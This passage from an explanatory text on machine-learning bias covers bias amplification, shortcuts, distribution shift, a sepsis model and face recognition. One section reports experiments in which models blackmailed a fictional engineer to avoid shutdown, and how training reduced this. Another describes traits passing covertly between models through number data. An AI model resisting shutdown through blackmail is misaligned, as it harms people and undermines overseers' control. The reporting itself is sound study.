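They worked out *b* once from the training labels and once from the model's answers on new pictures. Amplification is the second figure minus the first, or the reverse for activities where men were the majority in the training data. For cooking, women's share rose from 67% to 84%. (The paper's abstract gives 33% and 68%, which are the gaps between women and men.)

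Amplification averaged 5.0 percentage points over all activities, and 7.2 points where one gender already had at least 70% of the training pictures. In a second collection, where the model named objects as well as the person's gender, it averaged 3.6 points. Amplification varied widely between activities. Fewer than half showed any, but men's share of the people serving fell from 40% to 12%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the amplification with a program that checks the model's answers for a whole batch of pictures. If an activity's gender ratio is more than 5 percentage points from the ratio in the training data, the program lowers the scores of the answers causing the excess and runs the predictions again, for up to 100 rounds. On test pictures, this cut amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But men's share of the predicted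 cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. Because the program adjusts predictions towards the training ratio, even a perfect version would raise that share only to 33%.

Automated scoring can also amplify a gap in marks between groups of pupils. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) studies this for pupils learning English, and measures amplification as the gap between groups in the model's scores minus the gap in the labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human markers give high scores to 40% of other pupils and 25% of English learners. Among the other pupils, the model wrongly gives high scores to an extra 6% and wrongly withholds them from 4%, so 42% get high scores. Among English learners, it wrongly gives them to an extra 2% and withholds them from 7%, so 20% get high scores. The gap grows from 15 points to 22, an amplification of 7 points. *BRIDGE the Gap* attributes this widening to training that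 minimises average error, which gives a small group little weight.

### Captions that mention the unusual

Several studies found that image generators exaggerate the biases in their training data. Exaggeration should be less likely in a generator because it learns to produce varied pictures like those in its data, rather than one best answer. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) looked for the cause in Stable Diffusion, a generator whose training data is public.

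They generated pictures for 62 occupations, using four short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% in the generated ones. Across all occupations, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even balance of men and women than the training pictures.

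But the captions differed from the prompts. People tend to mention gender when it is unusual, just as they mention a banana's colour when it is green. Captions stated the gender in 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt that says only "engineer" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and women made up 10% of the engineers in the pictures with those captions too. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions and prompts that matched more closely.

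| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the skew added by the generator, because many captions state the gender and the generator follows them. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05. So the generator added some skew of its own, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

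Whatever the cause, someone who types "engineer" still gets women in only 10% of the pictures. But the cause affects the remedy, because adding pictures of female engineers with captions that say "female" may do little for prompts that leave the word out. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type.

The wording of the prompt also affects bias. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing the settings of the sampler, the procedure that turns random noise into a picture, can also raise or lower bias amplification without retraining.

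A builder can't get a particular share in a model's output just by putting that share in the training data. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) considers how to get a model to show women in each occupation at the rate found in official American statistics. Matching the training data to that rate isn't enough, and the paper identifies no training method that reliably works.

### Whatever separates the examples

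Johnson explains learning with a program that distinguishes skis from snowboards by length and width, without being told what either is for. The program finds the five known objects closest in size to a new one and gives it the label most of them have. If four are snowboards and one is a ski, it labels the new object a snowboard.

Suppose the person who measured the objects did all the skis in the morning and all the snowboards in the afternoon, and the records included the time. The time would separate skis from snowboards perfectly, better than length or width. A program that relied on it would also score perfectly on a test set from the same records, then fail in a shop. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but doesn't reliably predict it elsewhere.

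Photographs contain thousands of possible shortcuts, most of them undocumented. CelebA, for example, is a popular set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "wearing necktie" and "wearing lipstick". Models usually train on a version cropped to the face. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that the necktie is often outside the cropped picture, and that lipstick is hard to judge from the mouth alone. A model can still score well by working out whether the person is a man or a woman and answering accordingly, so builders who wanted a necktie detector may have got something closer to a gender detector.

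Chatbots can learn shortcuts from people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train four reward models and found that incidental features appeared at different rates in the replies people chose and those they rejected. A reward model can learn from such data to reward padding, even though people may have preferred the padded replies for their content.

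Deleting a sensitive feature doesn't stop a model from using others that are correlated with it. If race is missing, a postcode may be nearly as useful to the model. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem and argues that it has no purely technical solution, because the features that stand in for race may also carry information the model needs. Discouraging the model from using them can make it less accurate.

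### Data written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. This text can pass on traits that no reader would find in it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became fond of cats too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), it named the cat as its favourite animal enthusiastically, with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

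Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another team found it in a version of Gemma 3. The cause is in dispute. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a way to retrain a model that takes less computing power because it adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the original ones. That paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its retraining service works.

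If LoRA is the cause, the risk is lower for developers who retrain models in other ways. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same or closely matched models, so not just any text can influence any model this way. Even so, a builder reading the dataset would have found nothing wrong with those numbers.

Ordinary biases can pass along the same route more visibly. If a model writes "she" for most nurses and a developer trains the next model on its text, the new training data contains the same skew. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* leaves open whether such data compounds bias or mainly makes it harder to detect. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a longer loop that includes people. In hiring experiments, participants who worked with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly.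 Such decisions could then enter the records used to train later models.

### Is bias a data problem?

Yann LeCun, commenting on the blurred photograph of Obama, blamed the training pictures. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that cleaner data would help but probably wouldn't be enough. It says that language models typically exaggerate the biases in their data and also develop new ones, such as a preference for text written by language models over text written by people. That preference is a good example of a new bias because it is hard to trace to human writing. The general claim about exaggeration needs more care after Seshadri and colleagues' result, because comparing a model with its data can mislead if the two involve different kinds of text.

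Sara Hooker argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that fixing the data can't fully solve the problem of bias, because real data is messy and builders can't foresee every feature that will cause trouble. She therefore wants designers to consider how their own choices affect groups with few examples. One such choice is how long to train, since models tend to learn common patterns first. Another is whether to use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the model but can also weaken the influence of a small group.

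An experiment on compression illustrates her point. Developers often compress a model by deleting most of its internal numbers so that it will run on a phone. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained models on CelebA to recognise blond hair. In some of the models, they gradually removed 95% of the internal numbers during training. Overall accuracy was only slightly lower, at 93.39% in the compressed models and 94.73% in the full ones. But the false positive rate for men, the share of non-blond men labelled blond, rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for women. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures, and blond women 14%.

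These are relative changes, which make the effect on men look larger than it was. Their false positive rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, still well below the women's rate of over 4%. The result for age is more convincing. Older people already had a higher false positive rate than younger people, and compression raised it from 3.2% to about 4.3% while hardly changing the rate for younger people. The full and compressed models learned from the same pictures, so the extra errors came from the decision to compress, although the uneven data still helped determine which groups they affected.

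In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) varied the design of the model. They trained 29 types of neural network to recognise faces, in 355 runs with different settings, on data that contained equal numbers of men and women. For each test photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the model placed closer to it than any picture of the same person. The gap between the average counts for men and women varied widely across designs, and designs with lower overall error didn't reliably have smaller gaps. An automated search then found designs with both lower error and smaller gaps than the competitive standard ones.

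The experiment by Dooley and colleagues shows that two teams with the same data can build systems with very different gaps. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that bias is inherent in the networks' architectures. Equal numbers of men and women don't guarantee equally clear or varied photographs, and some designs may be less affected by the remaining differences.

### Equal numbers of faces

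*Gender Shades* encouraged the idea that training on a balanced mix of faces would make accuracy equal across groups. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes an early test by Albiero and colleagues, who trained networks from scratch on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of pictures of each sex. The accuracy gap between the sexes persisted.

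Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) did the same for race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. They built 89 training sets, each with 18 pictures of each of 5,000 people, and varied only the mix of the four categories the source dataset used: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. For each category, they measured how accurately the models could identify whether two photographs showed the same person. Their measure of bias was the variance of the four accuracies (the average squared distance from their mean), which is zero when a model is equally accurate for all four categories.

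| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.53 |
| 30% African, rest equal | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.24 |
| 30% Caucasian, rest equal | 71.9% | 71.6% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 74.6% | 11.40 |

Training on the set with extra African faces gave the same mean accuracy as training on the balanced set, with less variance between groups. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 9.0 points to 7.6, a smaller proportional drop than in the variance.

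In the third row, adding Caucasian faces, the group already ahead, also produced a smaller variance than the balanced set did. Of the 22 mixes closest to equal, 21 beat the balanced set. It would be strange if almost any small departure from equality made a model fairer, so the balanced run may have been somewhat unlucky. The experiment is better evidence that balance doesn't guarantee even results than that 30% African faces is the right mix.

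Other results in the paper don't depend on such small differences. A model trained only on Asian faces was right on 71.8% of pairs of Asian faces, while models trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces were right on 75.0% and 76.4%. Part of the reason may be that the Asian and Indian training photographs were mostly cropped more closely than the test photographs. Gwilliam and colleagues also found that adding pictures of people already in a dataset nearly always helped more than adding the same number of pictures of new people.

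*Frequency Matters* (2025) trained one model on the full balanced dataset and others with one group left out. The full dataset gave the best mean accuracy, 93.98%. Leaving out a group sharply reduced accuracy for that group and usually widened the accuracy gaps between groups. The exception was leaving out Caucasian faces, which narrowed the gaps mainly by making the model worse on Caucasian faces. A balanced dataset is therefore a sensible starting point, but builders still have to measure the errors for each group.

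### Four hundred programmers

These studies compare data with design, but people also blame programmers for bias. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested whether biased data or biased programmers were responsible, using a field experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Roughly 80% were attending a university boot camp, where the task was a graded assignment, and the rest were freelancers. Each had to write a program that predicted people's maths scores from the kind of information on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

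The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- One received representative training data.
- Another received what the trial's registration, by Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), calls a "dataset of convenience", a sample that fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths and was skewed against women.
- Another received the skewed data with a plain reminder that it might be biased.
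- The last received the skewed data, the reminder and a short jargon-free guide to correcting for a skewed sample.

The researchers also varied the rewards within each group. Students had to reach either a higher or a lower accuracy threshold to pass, and could earn more or less extra credit for the same improvement. To test for discrimination directly, they included pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

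Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their programs and responded more to the rewards, presumably because an extra hour of work achieved more. A company that gives its staff poor data may therefore also get less effort from them.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered, but did little to reduce the systematic error. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

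Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on an Implicit Association Test about gender and careers wrote less biased programs. However, errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially among men. This matters when a team averages its members' predictions. If two programs have errors with the same variance *σ*² and correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is

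*σ*² × (1 + *ρ*) / 2

Averaging two predictions halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but removes only a fifth of it if the correlation is 0.6 (an invented figure). Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's, although neither men nor women were less biased individually. The men's measured errors were correlated, like those of the five shoe reviewers who shared a blind spot.

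The experiment doesn't show that programmers matter little in general. The researchers chose how skewed the data would be, and better data would have helped less if the skew had been milder. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment provides little evidence about those groups. Most importantly, the engineers had no part in choosing the data. In most projects, someone on the builders' side decides what data to collect, and a programmer's assumptions can affect that choice and later look like a data problem.

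### How far good examples carry

Skewed examples can teach a model bad habits, so developers might hope that well-chosen examples will teach it good ones that hold up in new situations. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has tested this on conduct more serious than stereotyping. In its earlier experiments, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that would prevent this in older Claude models.

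Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training the model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios like the test reduced blackmail only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the sample answers also reasoned through the ethics. A dataset of 3 million tokens, in which the model advises users facing moral dilemmas, worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

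The advice data looked nothing like the test, so the model probably didn't improve by memorising answers. Training on this data also improved the model's behaviour on separate checks, while training on test-like cases did not. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour more than threefold by training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs.

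What a model learns from an example also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents describing how they should behave, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models ended up with different values. A developer who inspected only the final training set could not have predicted this.

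## Why a model can fail in a setting it was not built for

A model built with good data, sound labels and a careful design may still fail when somebody uses it in a different setting. *Identifying Systemic Bias in the Acquisition of Machine Learning Decision Aids* (2021) sets out two conditions for avoiding this. Yeung, Khan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote it for the US Department of Homeland Security, which runs airport screening and border control.

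Their first condition is statistical regularity, which means that the population in use matches the population in training. A face-matching program tuned at one airport may violate this condition at another, because the mix of travellers varies between airports. The second is contextual regularity, which means that the decision and its surroundings stay the same. A court violates this condition if it uses a reoffending score built for release decisions to set sentences, even if the defendants are the same people.

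A model that meets both conditions will perform, on average, about as well as it did on its test. Yeung and colleagues write that such a model is theoretically guaranteed to perform well, but this is true only if it did well on the test. For example, a shoe detector that missed every high heel in its test will keep missing them after deployment.

### What can change between training and use

Write *x* for what the model receives, such as an X-ray, and *y* for the correct answer, such as whether the patient is ill. Then *p*(*x*) is how common each kind of input is, and *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of each answer given the input. Together they describe the whole population:

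*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*|*x*)

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the probability of each outcome given an input, *p*(*y*|*x*), does not. For example, a hospital may start to see older patients, while a given shadow on a given patient's X-ray is as likely as before to indicate disease.

In a label shift, the base rate *p*(*y*) changes, but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used six public collections of chest X-rays. A collapsed lung appears in 0.3% of the images in a Spanish collection and 28.4% of those in an American one. A label shift also changes *p*(*y*|*x*), because a patient with the same faint sign is less likely to have the condition where it is rare, but a formula can predict this change.

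The same evidence can also come to support a different conclusion, which researchers call concept shift. *Science and Technology Studies*, a page from an online textbook on fairness, gives the example of a model trained on managers' annual reviews from the 1960s. Employers now expect more soft skills, so a record that earned a manager top marks back then might not do so today.

In practice, these changes usually occur together when a model moves to a new setting. Yang and colleagues compared their X-ray collections and found statistically significant differences in both the images and the base rates.

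### Giving some examples more weight

If only *p*(*x*) has changed, builders can correct for it with the data they already have. During training, they multiply the error on each example by a weight:

*w*(*x*) = *p*_use(*x*) / *p*_train(*x*)

The shoe detector's training set has 950 flat shoes and 50 heels, but in the shop where it will be used, half the shoes have heels. Each flat shoe therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each heel gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. Together, the 50 heels then count as much as the 950 flat shoes, so a model that fails on heels no longer scores well in training.

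After the correction, if one of the 50 pictures is blurred or has the wrong label, that mistake counts ten times. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives about 190 here, so the 1,000 pictures provide roughly as much information as 190 pictures with equal weights.

If the training set had no heels, the weight would be 0.5/0, and there would be no picture to apply it to. Reweighting can make rare cases count for more, but it can't supply missing ones. A bank that never lent to a certain kind of applicant, for example, has no repayment records for them to reweight. The method also fails if *p*(*y*|*x*) has changed, because it then gives more weight to outdated answers.

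Broad pretraining, in which developers first train a model on a huge and varied collection of data, leaves fewer kinds of cases missing from the model's training. The gains have been uneven. Wang and colleagues found that ten times as much data helped with differences between world regions but hardly with those between rich and poor homes. And even a very broad collection won't show how common a disease is at one particular hospital this winter, so someone there has to measure it.

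### One detector at two base rates

Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning it catches 95% of true cases, and a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows its results for 100,000 people.

| | 1 person in 20 is a real case | 1 person in 10,000 is a real case |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 5,000 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 4,750 | 9.5 |
| False alerts | 950 | 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 83% | 0.9% |

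The detector is equally good in both columns. A short formula gives the same result:

odds after an alert = odds before × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

Here the ratio is 0.95/0.01, or 95. If 1 person in 20 is a real case, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 95 to 19, which is 5 correct alerts for each false one. If only 1 person in 10,000 is a real case, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 105, which is about 105 false alerts for each correct one.

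Users who know the new base rate can work out how far to trust an alert, but this doesn't make the detector any better at distinguishing innocent people from those it is meant to flag. For 83% of alerts to be right at the lower base rate, the detector would have to flag only about one innocent person in 53,000, instead of one in 100. A company's claim of "95% detection, 1% false alarms" may be true, but a buyer can't work out from those figures alone what share of alerts will be right.

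### What each mistake costs

Whether an alert that is right 0.9% of the time is worth acting on depends on what happens next. Let *p* be the probability that the person flagged is a real case, *F* the cost of acting on a false alert and *M* the cost of missing a real case. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of ignoring the alert, *p* × *M*, is greater than the expected cost of acting on it, (1 − *p*) × *F*. That gives the threshold:

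act if *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

At an airport checkpoint, a false alert usually leads to a bag search, which travellers expect and which takes a minute or two. A missed weapon could lead to deaths on a plane. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless search, a search is justified when the chance of a weapon is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An alert that is right 0.9% of the time is therefore well worth checking.

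On a street, police check an alert by stopping someone, perhaps at gunpoint. Suppose that a stop is 50 times as bad as a bag search, and that a miss is only 100 times as bad as a bag search, since the police have other chances to find the weapon. The threshold is then 50/150, or 33%, and the same alert falls far below it. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about them, but any plausible set would give a higher threshold for the street than for the checkpoint. Face matching went through a similar change of setting when US immigration officers began scanning people on the street with an app called Mobile Fortify.

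Yeung and colleagues point out that the harm from false positives is easy to misjudge even at a checkpoint. Many fruitless searches can erode public trust, but a high false positive rate can look harmless because a missed weapon seems so much worse than an unnecessary search. It also matters whom the errors affect. A baggage scanner that mistakes toothbrushes for knives slightly delays nearly every traveller, whereas a risk model that flags people from certain postcodes burdens the same people repeatedly.

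### The portability trap

People can adjust a threshold for a new decision only if somebody notices that the decision is new. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that programmers' training makes this harder to notice. Programmers learn to admire code that runs anywhere. Machine learning practitioners also group problems by the kind of output they need, so the same method for sorting cases into two classes may be used to predict reoffending, loan defaults and poor job performance.

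Selbst and colleagues use the term "portability trap" for the mistake of moving a tool from the social setting it was designed for to another without understanding how the difference may make it misleading or harmful. They illustrate it with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of generators and light bulbs that French engineers had developed for use in West Africa. The equipment failed in part because the engineers hadn't considered how villagers would share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity.

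Techniques for moving a model between settings treat a new context as a change in *p*(*x*, *y*). Selbst and colleagues also make the stronger claim that this is "not sufficiently expressive" to capture changes in social context. They state the claim in a sentence or two without working through a case, so it is worth testing on some examples.

Formulas for how data changes between settings cover a fair number of these failures. *Science and Technology Studies* mentions a voice recogniser built for Australian accents that fails in the United States, where the program receives different sounds. It also describes a hypothetical chatbot whose snarky replies people enjoy on a gaming site but find offensive on a site for loan applications. If *y* is whether users approve of a reply, *p*(*y*|*x*) differs between the two sites.

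A software company might promise that, with certain thresholds, a court's treatment of Black and white defendants will differ by no more than a stated amount. Selbst and colleagues point out that the promise may fail if judges follow the software's recommendations only some of the time, especially if they depart from them more often for one group. But a statistician could model this by treating the judge's decision as another variable with its own probabilities, provided someone collects data on what judges do.

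Suppose a court scores the same defendants with the same tool twice, once to decide on release and again to set their sentences. The defendants, their records and their chances of reoffending are the same both times, so *p*(*x*, *y*) hasn't changed and no test for distribution shift would detect a problem. Yet a sentence has purposes that a decision about release doesn't share. Selbst and colleagues list seven traditional reasons for punishment, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution, and a reoffending score bears mainly on one of them, keeping dangerous people locked up.

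Their claim is correct if the mathematics includes only *p*(*x*, *y*). The mathematics can be extended to include how harmful each kind of mistake is, as in the comparison of the checkpoint and the street. But that harm depends on the purpose of a court, which cannot be determined from data on defendants, however much is collected.

### Equal on the test, different in use

Even a builder who knows how the new setting differs may be unable to predict how a model will behave there. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe how one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but may behave differently in a new setting. Which model a builder gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used at the start of training.

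A small example shows how. In a hospital's records, two signs of an illness, *a* and *b*, always occur together. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the patient is ill exactly when both are 1. The model computes

score = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*

and flags the patient if the score is above 0.5. Because *a* and *b* are always equal, training changes the two weights by the same amount at every step, until they add up to 1. It never changes the difference between them.

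| | Starting weights | Final weights | Errors on the test | Score for a patient with sign *a* only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | None | 0.6 (flagged) |
| Model 2 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.7 | None | 0.3 (not flagged) |

If a second hospital has patients with only one of the signs, the two models will disagree about each of them, and the first hospital's data could not have shown which model was better.

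D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from shortcuts that the training data favours. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious moles. The marks helped to predict the label, so any model that fit that data as well as possible would have used them, and retraining from a different starting point wouldn't have helped. With underspecification, some of the models that perform equally well on the original data may work well in the new setting and others badly.

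To find out how common this is, researchers repeatedly trained models of the kind companies deploy, varying only choices that left the ordinary test score unchanged. They then stress-tested the models, for example by scoring them separately on each group or by altering one detail of an input to see whether the answer changed. Models with the same test score performed differently on the stress tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records.

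A company that checks one version of a model and later retrains it on the same data can't assume the new version will behave the same way. But if many models tie on the ordinary test, a builder may be able to pick the one that does best on the stress tests without losing any accuracy.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Some of the most thorough tests of these ideas have come from hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes the record-keeping software used by more than half of American hospitals and health systems, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company developed the first version with data from 2013 to 2015 on more than 400,000 patient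 encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

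Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic replied, in part, that a higher threshold would suit senior doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives. That is a fair point about who receives the alerts, but the model would have missed even more patients at a higher threshold.

Both the new population and the training labels contributed to the problem. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, on how Epic labelled cases. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used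 a stricter definition and left out scores from after treatment had begun. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Some of the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore comes from the difference in definitions.

A later study gives better evidence about the effect of changing hospitals because it used the same definition of sepsis at every site. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old model and its successor on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 at one system to 0.84 at another. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis,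 more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

Each hospital can adjust the new version to its own past patients, and all four had done so. The table shows the results with each threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
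| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version of the model outperformed the old one at all four sites. But even after local adjustment, the same score meant different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Michigan also had the lowest share of correct alerts, despite having the second-highest base rate, because the model was worse at distinguishing cases from non-cases among its patients.

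Local adjustment probably helped, but the study can't show by how much, since no hospital ran the new model without it. Epic had also changed the algorithm and the label. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that the new version trains on Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues also used to grade it. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

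### Fairness that stayed behind

Corrections for bias can also fail to transfer. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to recognise three conditions and to identify X-rays with no sign of disease. Without correction, the rate at which models missed an enlarged heart, for instance, differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several methods closed gaps like this on new X-rays from Boston with little loss of accuracy. Some gave more weight to under-represented groups, and others trained the model to discard information about age, race or sex.

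Yang and colleagues then ran the models on X-rays from other places, including California, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but this did not hold for fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic they studied, the models with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

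Moving a model to a new hospital can create a gap in error rates between groups, because the move doesn't affect every group equally. One model, trained on Californian X-rays, was about equally likely to label a sick man or a sick woman healthy. On X-rays from Boston, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and only 0.8 for men. A fairness test on the Californian X-rays would have been accurate but would not have revealed this gap.

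The study's results can also help builders who have data from only one place choose a model. On average, models whose internal numbers contained the least information about patients' age, race and sex had smaller gaps elsewhere than models chosen for having the smallest gap in the builders' own data. This fits the idea of shortcuts, since a link between race and disease in one hospital's records may not exist in another's. But choosing models this way may not suit every illness, since sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer.

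### Old defendants and untested prisoners

Courts and prisons have the same difficulties with risk scores, and usually have much less data for checking them. In "Danger Ahead" (2018), John Logan Koepke and David Robinson considered American courts that were reforming bail while adopting tools trained on pre-reform records. They called the results "zombie predictions" because the tools would keep predicting the risks of a system that no longer existed.

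A risk model can become inaccurate when a court starts sending defendants text-message reminders of their hearings. Suppose that 20 in 100 defendants with a certain record used to miss their hearings, and that reminders cut this to 14 (invented figures). The defendants' records have not changed, but *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of a missed hearing given the record, has fallen. A tool trained on the old cases will still report a 20% risk, and judges may jail people because of a risk that the reminders have already reduced. Retraining on new cases would help, but they take time to build up, and the court only learns whether defendants attend their hearings if it releases them.

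Sometimes nobody has checked whether a tool works for the people it scores. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man who had spent more than 30 years in Canadian federal prisons, challenged five tests that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their makers had developed and tested them mostly on people who weren't Indigenous. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges held that the prison service had broken a law requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known for years of concerns that the tests might be culturally biased, but it had kept using them without doing research to settle the matter, even though such research was feasible.

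The court did not find that the tests were wrong about Indigenous prisoners, and Ewert's claim of unequal treatment under the Canadian constitution failed because there wasn't enough evidence that the tests overstated these prisoners' risk. The two dissenting judges thought the law required the prison service only to keep accurate records of the test scores, not to study whether the tests worked. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), Ewert would still have to go back to court to challenge any particular decision about him.

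## Face recognition at the border and in police work

An airport and a police force can use the same face-matching software for different tasks. In both places, the software turns each face into an embedding and scores how similar two embeddings are. At a passport gate, it does one-to-one matching, comparing the traveller with the photograph in the passport. At some departure gates, it searches a short list of the people booked on the flight. Police mostly use one-to-many matching, searching many stored faces for a match to a picture of someone they can't name.

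| | Airport gate | Picture from a crime | Phone check in the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Picture** | Posed, well lit and easy to retake | CCTV, doorbell or phone footage, often blurred or at an angle | An officer's snapshot, in whatever light there is |
| **Compared with** | One passport photograph or a passenger list | Often millions of photographs | Often millions of photographs |
| **Is the person among them?** | Almost always | Often unknown | Often unknown |
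| **Whom a wrong match affects** | The traveller, who has a passport to show | A stranger in the database, who doesn't know about the search | The person the officer has stopped |

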